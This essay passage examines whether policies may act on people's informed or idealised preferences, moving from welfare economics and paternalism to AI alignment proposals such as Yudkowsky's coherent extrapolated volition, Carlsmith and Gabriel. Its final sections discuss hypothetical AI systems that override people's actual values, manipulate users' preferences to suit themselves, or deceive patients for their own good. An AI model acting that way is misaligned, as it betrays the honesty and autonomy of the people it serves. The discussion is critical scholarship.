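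This objection matters because an inner agent would have been a very good answer to Williams' argument. The council could have told an angry resident that part of her already wanted the new pipes, so it was satisfying a preference somebody held. Harsanyi suggested something similar when he wrote of preferences at a deeper level. Without the inner agent, the purified preference is only one she would have in other circumstances.

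Fumagalli describes a dilemma for anyone who measures welfare by informed preferences. If people actually have these preferences, the preferences seem to require an inner agent to hold them. If they are merely hypothetical, they may have too little to do with the person's welfare. Mario Rizzo presses the second point in *The Problem of Counterfactual Preferences* (2025). In a passage Fumagalli quotes, he calls the connection between satisfying counterfactual preferences and the actual individual's welfare "tenuous". He also holds that desires underlie preferences, and that what is good for a person is what she desires.

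Together, these claims support the worry about preferences that people never come to hold. They imply that new pipes are good for the resident only if they serve something she actually desires, such as her health.

Fumagalli also treats Rizzo's criticism as applying only to ideal preferences. But if the resident refuses to believe a leaflet about lead, the preference she would have had if she had believed it is just as counterfactual as the one she would have with complete information.

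Beck (2023), in *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification by arguing that it does not depend on an inner agent. An economist can instead compare the preferences a person shows in different situations and ask which fits best with the person's other attitudes. For example, an employee might never sign the pension form, but keep a savings chart on the fridge and regret every month in which she saves nothing. Her wish to save fits her other attitudes better than her failure to sign does, so the economist has good reason to act on that wish.

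This answers Williams' worry for people like her, because she really has the preference, even if she does not always act on it. It cannot help with someone who has never wanted new pipes in any situation, because that person has no such preference to select.

### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, would stop measuring people's advantage by their preferences altogether. He thinks it is in each person's interest to have the opportunity to satisfy any preference she has now or might come to have. Qizilbash explains that these preferences need not be rational or informed. The daughter in Egonsson's story loves hard rock. If her parents gave her a token for a record shop, she could buy hard rock today or keep the token in case she ever comes to like Schubert, and her parents would not need to decide which preference is the true one.

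Sugden is also a contractarian, who thinks that principles for society must rest on an agreement that each person has reason to accept from her own point of view. He addresses his proposals not to a planner but to the people who would live under them, whom he calls "individuals as directors of their lives". Paternalist advice has no proper audience on this approach, because it is odd to recommend that people accept being overruled for their own good. A contractarian can instead recommend that they all accept an arrangement from which each expects to benefit.

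Sugden's standard avoids counting the benefit of satisfying a preference that nobody holds, but something like the original problem can return. If the council gives a resident a free water filter and she leaves it in its box because she thinks lead is harmless, she has the opportunity to drink clean water but goes on drinking lead. An opportunity she will never want to use may be worth as little to her as the classical record on the daughter's shelf. The standard also gives less guidance about the water main than about the filter, because the residents share the main and cannot each have the one they want.

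In *Preferences versus opportunities*, Fumagalli (2022) accepts that economists face serious conceptual and practical difficulties when they judge welfare by preferences, but argues that opportunities would be no more reliable.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson still use preferences, but only as evidence of what makes people better off. They hold that getting what one prefers is never itself what makes one better off, whatever conditions we impose on the preference. If a woman is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do so, her choice of one job over another is good evidence that it will suit her better, and we can rely on that evidence without knowing what welfare consists in.

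Of these proposals, this one deals most directly with the missing preference. Clean water benefits the resident because it is good for her health, so nobody has to prefer it. Her wish to keep the old pipes is poor evidence about her welfare because she is a bad judge of the risks of lead, so the council may rely on doctors instead. Hausman argues that we can do this without a complete theory, because we know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make people's lives better.

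The evidential view works less well when the evidence conflicts. For example, a happiness survey and residents' choices might favour the swimming pool, while medical records favour the pipes. Hersch (2015), in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?*, argues that the evidential view often gives officials no more reason to use one measure than another. Fumagalli adds that we need some idea of what a person's good is before we can know whether she is a good judge of it.

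A council that treats preferences as evidence can also no longer claim to be giving people what they want, a claim that Sen and Williams thought central to the appeal of utilitarianism.

### Fumagalli's modest correction

Fumagalli thinks we can still identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, provided we correct them only modestly. In his view, an economist can specify what information a preference must rest on and how consistent it must be, and then see which preferences qualify, without needing to find an inner agent.

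He illustrates this with a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised. They set aside choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Among the remaining choices, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Where the choices conflict, they leave the answer open. If neither of the student's answers about the mug rests on a mistake, they would say only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to the student. He is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $9 than with the mug, but we cannot say whether he would gain by exchanging it for $5.

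Fumagalli argues that informed and consistent preferences track a person's welfare because people who have them tend to do better. Someone who misunderstands the options often fails to get what they are after. Inconsistency can also cost people money. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea might pay 10p each time to swap his drink for one he prefers. After three swaps he would have the drink he started with and 30p less.

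These are good reasons to trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones, but Hausman and McPherson could accept them too. If satisfying informed preferences *tends* to make people better off, those preferences are good evidence of welfare. It does not follow that welfare consists in satisfying them, or that satisfying an informed preference benefits someone who never forms it.

Fumagalli has two further possible replies. First, he holds that what is good for a person is what their informed self would prefer for them as they actually are. The informed self therefore acts as an advisor, and a good advisor will allow for lasting errors. Second, he allows that satisfying an informed preference may sometimes improve a person's life by making them content. But people who never accept the correction are the least likely to feel content. Their advisor would have to find some other benefit,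 such as better health, and that benefit would then explain why the policy was good for them.

### When the policy changes the preferences

Most of these proposals suit small interventions best. Moving the fruit in a canteen changes what people choose for lunch but leaves most of their other attitudes unchanged, so an economist can use those attitudes to judge between an apple and a cake. In *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare*, Lukas Beck argues that large interventions are different. The philosophy paper listing site The Philosophy Paperboy dates the paper to January 2026.

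One of Beck's examples is Ljubljana, which announced in 2007 that it would close its centre to cars. Many people protested, but the car-free centre became popular once it was in place. Some of the protesters may have learned that the shops would survive. But living with a car-free centre may also have changed how much they enjoyed being outdoors and how much they minded a slower journey. If so, an economist who wants to know which view of the scheme fits best with people's other attitudes will get different answers before and after the change.

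Beck also describes a law that would allow shops to sell only the energy-efficient version of an appliance. Suppose this version offers buyers an equal chance of gaining €1,500 and of losing €1,000. Before the law, people compare it with the safe option they are used to, and losses trouble them twice as much as gains please them, so they value it at

½ × 1,500 − ½ × 2 × 1,000 = −€250.

After the law, the gamble has become normal. If people now weigh losses and gains equally, they value the same appliance at

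½ × 1,500 − ½ × 1,000 = +€250.

Nobody has learned anything or made a mistake. People oppose the law until it passes and favour it afterwards.

Beck recommends treating the preference itself as fuzzy, so that the appliance is worth somewhere between −€250 and +€250, instead of asking which valuation is the true one. Since Beck also regards preferences as evidence of welfare, officials may use other evidence, such as trial results, to decide where in that range the value lies. But they should not go outside the range. If people would not choose the policy under any of the relevant conditions, Beck thinks officials should not impose it, even when other evidence suggests it would benefit them.

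This largely meets Williams' worry in the appliance case, because people will actually hold the more favourable preference once the law is in force. The case of the lead pipes is harder. Beck follows Bernheim in excluding choices that rest on false beliefs, so the resident's present opposition does not count. If we replace it with what she would choose after accepting the evidence, we again rely on a preference she may never have, and the limit on what officials may do gives her little protection. If we do not replace it, we may have no preferences of hers to consult.

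Beck's limit on officials is based on their right to act, not on welfare. A policy that goes against everything people value would not be legitimate, even if it did them good.

### The case for acting

John Stuart Mill believed that a person's own good is not enough to justify forcing them to do anything, but Qizilbash recalls an exception he allowed. Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will collapse, Mill thought the passer-by should normally just warn the man and let him decide.

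Mill's reasoning relies on the man's existing desire not to fall into the river, and on the assumption that he would turn back if he knew the danger. It provides a much weaker justification for stopping him when there has been time to explain. If the man listens to the warning, thinks it foolish and walks on, he still doesn't want to fall, but he now also wants to act on his own judgement of the bridge. A passer-by who seizes him overrides that wish.

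Harsanyi was nearly as cautious, despite his definition of true preferences. In a later essay on how far a democratic society should let people make their own mistakes, he concluded that it may use coercion only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person concerned, though he did not rule out gentler methods. A theorist can therefore measure welfare by corrected preferences without being committed to enforcing them.

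Rawls offers a more general justification. He asks which principles people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, their abilities or their values. He thinks they would want some protection against their own irrationality, and would authorise others to act for them when they could not act rationally. Anyone acting for another person must follow that person's settled preferences and interests as far as these are not irrational. They must also be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once his or her rational powers have developed or recovered.

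This fits a patient with a high fever who tries to leave hospital in the middle of the night, but it fits the lead-pipe resident badly. She runs a business, can follow an argument, and distrusts the council because it once lied to her about flooding. She has not lost any of her faculties, so the council cannot claim that she will agree once she recovers them. Rawls also warns that the prospect of later consent does not justify "assaults on one's convictions and character", which would rule out a campaign that made her agree by wearing her down.

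Qizilbash notes that research on public opinion could show whether people would accept being nudged. Sunstein found widespread support in several countries for the kinds of nudge that democracies have adopted or seriously considered, but Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein found several signs of hostility to libertarian paternalism. Even wide support would not mean that everyone agrees, but a person who has actually agreed to a pension default has much less reason to complain than one who would have agreed if she were wiser.

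### The case against acting

Qizilbash argues that even someone who identifies welfare with informed preferences has good reasons to reject libertarian paternalism as a general policy. One reason is that people want to run their own lives. James Griffin counted autonomy among the things that make a life go well, and wrote that he would not let someone else take charge of his life even if he constantly made a mess of it and the other person could do better. An informed person may therefore prefer making some mistakes to having others prevent them.

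Critics similarly complain that nudges can take away some of a person's control over their choices without forcing them to do anything. For example, a firm may let employees opt out of its pension but design the form to exploit the fact that they rarely read their letters, counting on them to stay in.

Qizilbash also thinks that Sunstein and Thaler set the standard of rationality too high. They argue that so long as people are not "choosing perfectly", changing how their options are presented could improve their lives, and they compare ordinary people with a novice who plays chess against an expert. Since nobody chooses perfectly, this argument could justify interfering almost anywhere. Mill required much less of the people he consulted about which of two pleasures was better. They needed to have experienced both, and such people may be competent judges without satisfying all the axioms of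 rational choice.

Planners are subject to the same biases as everyone else, and some care more about their department's budget than about the public's welfare. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, who judged actions by the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them, and Qizilbash suspects that he would have opposed a rule allowing such wide interference. Suppose officials intervene ten times under such a rule. Eight interventions each add 5 to welfare and two each subtract 30, for a total of 40 − 60 = −20. Most of the interventions were worthwhile, and each may have looked so to the official responsible, but people would have been better off without the policy.

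Sunstein replies that such general arguments show too little about particular cases. Autonomy is one value among several, and a small loss of control sometimes brings a large gain in health. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects only to the consequences. If the council knows that the pipes are poisoning people, it cannot ignore the danger because officials elsewhere have made mistakes about pensions.

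### Better off but wronged

Griffin's argument makes autonomy part of a person's welfare, so a loss of autonomy is weighed along with everything else that affects welfare. Sugden, by contrast, says that his reason for ruling out paternalism is not that it has bad consequences, all things considered.

Suppose a resident owns the lead pipe that runs from the street to his kitchen. The council offers to replace it for free. He reads the offer and refuses. While he is on holiday, workers let themselves in, replace the pipe and leave the kitchen as they found it. If his better health is worth 5 to him and his loss of control over his home counts as −2, he is better off by 3. He is not discontented, either, because he never finds out.

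Yet the council has wronged him, because it entered his house without permission and took a decision that was his to take. The complaint does not depend on the secret intrusion having left him worse off overall, and would still stand if the new pipe had saved his life. If he later learned what happened and was grateful, he might forgive the council, which would make sense only if it had wronged him.

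People who judge policies by welfare alone can treat this complaint only as a guide to what usually turns out well. They can object that a council that breaks into houses will frighten people and lose their trust, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with an intrusion nobody discovers.

People can also lose welfare without anyone wronging them. Suppose the council publishes the medical evidence, lets both sides speak, and holds a fair vote between the water main and the pool, which the main wins. A resident who had looked forward to the pool is disappointed for years, and a utilitarian must count this against the scheme. But being outvoted does not wrong her. Somebody had to decide about the main, and the vote gave the council authority to replace it, whether or not she would have agreed if she had fully understood the effects of lead.

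The discontent in Williams' example is a loss of this kind. It affects whether the policy does more good than harm, but doesn't settle whether the administration had the right to act. A large enough gain in health can outweigh the disappointment about the pool, but would not by itself entitle the council to enter the house of the man who refused.

The case for acting is also stronger when others are at risk. If the man has young children who drink the water, the council is no longer acting only for his good, and Mill's principle allows it to use force to prevent harm to others. It may still have to ask a court for permission, and it ought to tell him what it is doing. It could then say that his children's safety matters more than his refusal, without claiming that he really wanted the new pipe.

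## Extrapolated volition and values nobody yet holds

When a council convinces a resident that lead is harmful, it changes one of her beliefs but leaves most of her values the same. Some theorists imagine much larger changes and ask what people would want if they knew more, had thought further, and had become wiser or kinder, perhaps after many years of living and arguing together. What a person or group would want under these conditions is called their extrapolated volition.

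Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave the best-known account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it as the goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, not as a theory of welfare or a guide for governments. He thought programmers might easily choose the wrong moral principles for such an AI, and had no special right to choose them for everyone else. They should instead build it to work out what humanity would want under four conditions:

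1. People know more.
2. They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were.
4. They "had grown up farther together", so that they have influenced one another.

The first two conditions resemble Harsanyi's definition of true preferences, but the other two can change a person's character and values. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count, and should be able to rewrite or replace its own procedure if they would want that.

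People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. The entry *coherent extrapolated volition* on the online forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that the AI should act only on the parts that agree and otherwise keep people's options open. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

### Fred and the two boxes

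Yudkowsky introduces volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but we know it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B. He gives four explanations of why handing over box A would not help Fred: Fred would be happier on opening box B, he would later wish he had chosen it, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts.

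These explanations agree in Fred's case, but the first appeals to felt satisfaction, the second to a preference Fred will come to have, the third to one he already has, and only the fourth to an idealised preference. In a second example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask him how to design a benevolent AI. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky thinks different possible Freds would give different answers, and asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them.

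| Reason for following Fred's volition | Box B | The educated Fred's AI |
|---|---|---|
| He will be happier | Yes, once he opens it | Uncertain |
| He will later approve | Yes, once he opens it | Perhaps only if he comes to share the educated Fred's values |
| It serves something he wants now | Yes, he wants the diamond | Partly, since he already wants to avoid some disasters |
| He would choose it under better conditions | Yes | Yes, but different Freds would choose different AIs |

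Suppose we give Fred box B and he refuses to believe that it contains the diamond. He never opens it and never forgives us. Williams' objection applies, because Fred remains mistaken and discontented. But he owns a diamond, as he wanted. His desire for a diamond would survive the correction of his one false belief, and that desire gives us a reason to choose box B that does not depend on a preference he lacks.

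### Distance, spread and muddle

One of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far we can trust an extrapolation is distance, which covers how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

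Spread measures how unpredictable the volition is. For example, there may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures how much a person's wishes contradict each other. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain if you did not get one, your volition is muddled.

Yudkowsky illustrates a medium distance with a case in which Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This extrapolation changes Fred's character, but it starts from a moral belief and a hope he already has, much as Williams' account of reasons starts from a person's existing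 motives.

### From one false belief to a different set of values

Longer extrapolations may have no such starting point. Yudkowsky mentions the end of private property as a change that might shock people today. Suppose the AI predicts that after several centuries of learning and growing together, people would want to abolish it. A woman owns an orchard that her grandmother planted, and cares deeply that it belongs to her family. We can apply Williams' argument as follows:

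1. The AI abolishes private property because people would want this after developing further.
2. The woman may never develop in that way.
3. If she does not, she may never want to give up the orchard.
4. The AI is then acting on a preference she will never have.
5. She still wants the orchard and knows she has lost it, so she may always be discontented.
6. Her discontent counts against the change, since Yudkowsky intends the AI to help people.
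7. So her extrapolated volition is not enough to justify what the AI does to her.

The second step is more secure here than in the case of the lead pipes. A resident could learn about lead in an afternoon, but the woman cannot live through several centuries of moral development that take place only in the AI's model. She also need not have made any mistake. The council could also point out that the resident already wanted to be healthy, whereas losing the orchard may not serve anything the woman now wants.

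A defender could reply that we often act on values people do not yet hold. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old baby has nothing like a wish to become an adult, yet parents raise children to be adults. But most children actually grow up and come to value the abilities their parents gave them. If the woman never develops as the AI's model predicts, she will not come to value the loss of her orchard.

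### What the safeguards answer

Yudkowsky comes close to Williams' objection when he discusses how people should treat each other. He thinks we should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond what the friend would readily accept. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that should settle the matter, and we should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. This would count against Williams' utilitarian administration. But Yudkowsky's reason is that people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives, and he says different precautions apply to a powerful AI. A perfectly reliable AI would remove this reason for deferring to Fred, but it would not give Fred the preference he lacks or make him content.

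Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should let distance, spread and muddle weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning against it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good one to stop people from destroying it. The rule would probably protect the woman's orchard, since abolishing property requires large-scale action. It protects people less well from prohibitions. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might regard sending children to school as a crime. Parents whom the AI stopped from doing so could be as discontented as the woman without her orchard.

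Discounting muddled volitions may also work against the people Williams had in mind. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition muddled, and his rules give muddled opposition less weight. Stubborn people could therefore have less power to block a policy than opponents whose wishes are consistent.

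Yudkowsky weakened these rules before he finished the essay. He came to see them as features of a world people might choose to live in, and would build them into the original AI only if they did not make its procedure too hard to revise. The preference for short distances therefore does not firmly limit what the AI may do.

People might also be able to opt out through the provision that the AI should interpret their wishes as they would want. If they would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated volition, it should replace itself or shut down. But the AI consults their extrapolated selves about this too. The woman's protest stops the AI only if it remains after extrapolation, so the provision relies on the selves whose authority she disputes. Those selves might be good advisors who care how she will actually feel, but the definition does not guarantee it.

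Yudkowsky also wants the AI to look for future regret, and writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This is a better answer to Williams, because it considers how actual people will react. Yet Yudkowsky doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and he expects even a very good future to contain something that would horrify us. He is right that horror is not always a good reason to prevent a change. But attitudes to interracial marriage changed over generations, as people argued and children grew up with different views. An AI that made comparable changes in ten years would impose them on people who still held the old values.

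He considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. This would give some weight to the preferences of only one actual person.

The most modest version of the proposal is the best answer to Williams' objection. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to provide emergency help and leave them to decide their own future, voting directly once they were wise enough. Most people already want to survive, so an AI that only prevented disasters would seldom need to appeal to values they lack. They could also come to hold new values by actually developing. But even this AI might choose measures that matched no individual's best decision, because it would look for something acceptable across many predictions about humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky also thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing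 them its reasoning, so someone who disliked the result might never learn what had persuaded their extrapolated self.

Yudkowsky says that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to agree with them. People who disagreed would still be unable to avoid what the AI did. Some people discussing the proposal online have objected, much as Williams did, that it would be wrong for an AI to promote extrapolated values that conflict with people's actual ones.

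### Carlsmith on choosing an idealised self

Yudkowsky's AI needs a procedure for extrapolating people before it can work out which procedure they would prefer. He accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and does not mind this as long as the world is a nice place to live. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this variation more troubling. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), he examines the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value.

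Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain why in terms he understands. Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but he can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about.

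He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. If idealising an altruist includes reading the novel, the result is an egoist who is glad to have read it. If it does not, the result may still be an altruist. To decide which result counts, we need to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing so:

- We could use one procedure for everyone, such as giving them full information. But people might end up with different values if they learned the same facts in a different order, and facts alone may not settle conflicts between their values.
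- We could let people's present attitudes decide. But they may be unsure which procedure they want, or prefer one that keeps them ignorant.
- We could let their idealised attitudes decide. But we would already need a procedure to find out what those are. It also proves little if a procedure produces people who approve of it, because brainwashing could do the same.

Carlsmith allows that different idealisation procedures may partly agree. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating as many bricks as possible, so he can safely regard that as a mistake. But he concludes that idealised selves are no more than possible advisors. He must decide how far to trust them, and may reject their values even if every procedure leads to the same self.

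This argument is parallel to Williams' objection. Carlsmith asks whether we should force the truth on the idealised version of someone who would choose to remain deceived, but he wants to know what makes things valuable, not whether a policy would leave real people discontented. If he is right, the woman with the orchard can also complain that the AI may be unable to say it is following *her* values, because its choice of procedure partly determined what they would become.

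### Actual and informed preferences as aims for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things an AI might follow, including people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and moral values. One option is for the AI to follow the actual preferences people reveal through their behaviour. But many different sets of preferences could explain the same behaviour, and behaviour provides little evidence of what people would prefer in rare situations such as emergencies. People also want things that harm them or others, and those who have suffered long deprivation may have learned to want too little.

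An AI that followed informed preferences would do what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well about how to achieve their aims. Gabriel agrees that this would avoid many errors. But the AI would have to correct the preferences it observed, so it could no longer rely on observation alone. And a well-informed person may still want to harm themselves or someone else, so Gabriel thinks we might need further limits on what the AI may do.

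Gabriel's criticisms here concern bad preferences that survive correction, whereas Williams worries about people who never form the corrected ones. Gabriel comes closer to Williams when he discusses moral disagreement. He argues that even if we found the true moral theory, we probably could not persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason, so an AI that followed it would impose values on people who rejected them. He calls this domination, and would object to it even if those people were not discontented.

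Gabriel recommends looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. We might find principles that people around the world already share, perhaps including human rights, or let people discuss principles and vote on them. He adds that people should continue to endorse the principles after seeing them in practice. This requirement addresses Williams' concern directly, because it depends on what actual people think once they live with the result, though a vote can still leave a minority discontented. Gabriel also suggests Rawls' thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. That may be a good test of fairness, but nobody is in that position, so real people may reject what they would have chosen there.

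### Recent alternatives

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the actual preferences people reveal through behaviour are not enough to guide AI. Researchers disagree about what to use instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of people's values, much as Hausman and McPherson treat them as evidence of welfare, and proposes standards suited to an AI's social role. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help us discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Like Carlsmith's argument, these doubts are about whether there is a single target to aim at, and they would remain even if nobody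 were discontented.

An AI could also help people form better preferences instead of predicting them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a language model that guides users through a conversation about their values and helps them turn these into definite preferences. If someone forms a new preference this way, the AI can follow a preference she actually holds. Like the council's information campaign, this will not produce the missing preference in people who refuse to take part or who keep their errors after reflecting.

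It also gives the AI a chance to influence what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. If we judge an AI only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot distinguish one that respects their agency from one that changes their wants to suit itself. An AI could end the discontent Williams describes by making people want what it had predicted they would want. The woman would then be glad to lose her orchard, but her approval might prove no more than the approval of Williams' brainwashed convert does.

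Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, set fixed limits on what an AI may do to satisfy people. It should solve their problems well, but must remain accurate, honest and lawful even when they would prefer otherwise. Kazeev and Phan say these standards reflect what people want from AI when they think about it, though in practice people often reward agreement and flattery. They accept that the standards exclude many actual preferences.

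Kazeev and Phan also recognise that an AI judged only by results might learn to deceive people for their own good. For example, it might exaggerate a treatment's chances of success so that a patient keeps taking it. They forbid this even when the lie would help. The AI may choose carefully what to emphasise, but it may not invent facts. This rules out one way of making people content with a correction they would otherwise reject.

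Their proposal allows for users' discontent. They expect people to abandon an assistant that lectures them whenever they ask for a sales pitch, so they would let it write a persuasive pitch but not a false testimonial. Developers have to pay attention to what users actually want because users can switch to a competitor. The woman with the orchard could not switch to another AI if the one that abolished private property governed the whole world.
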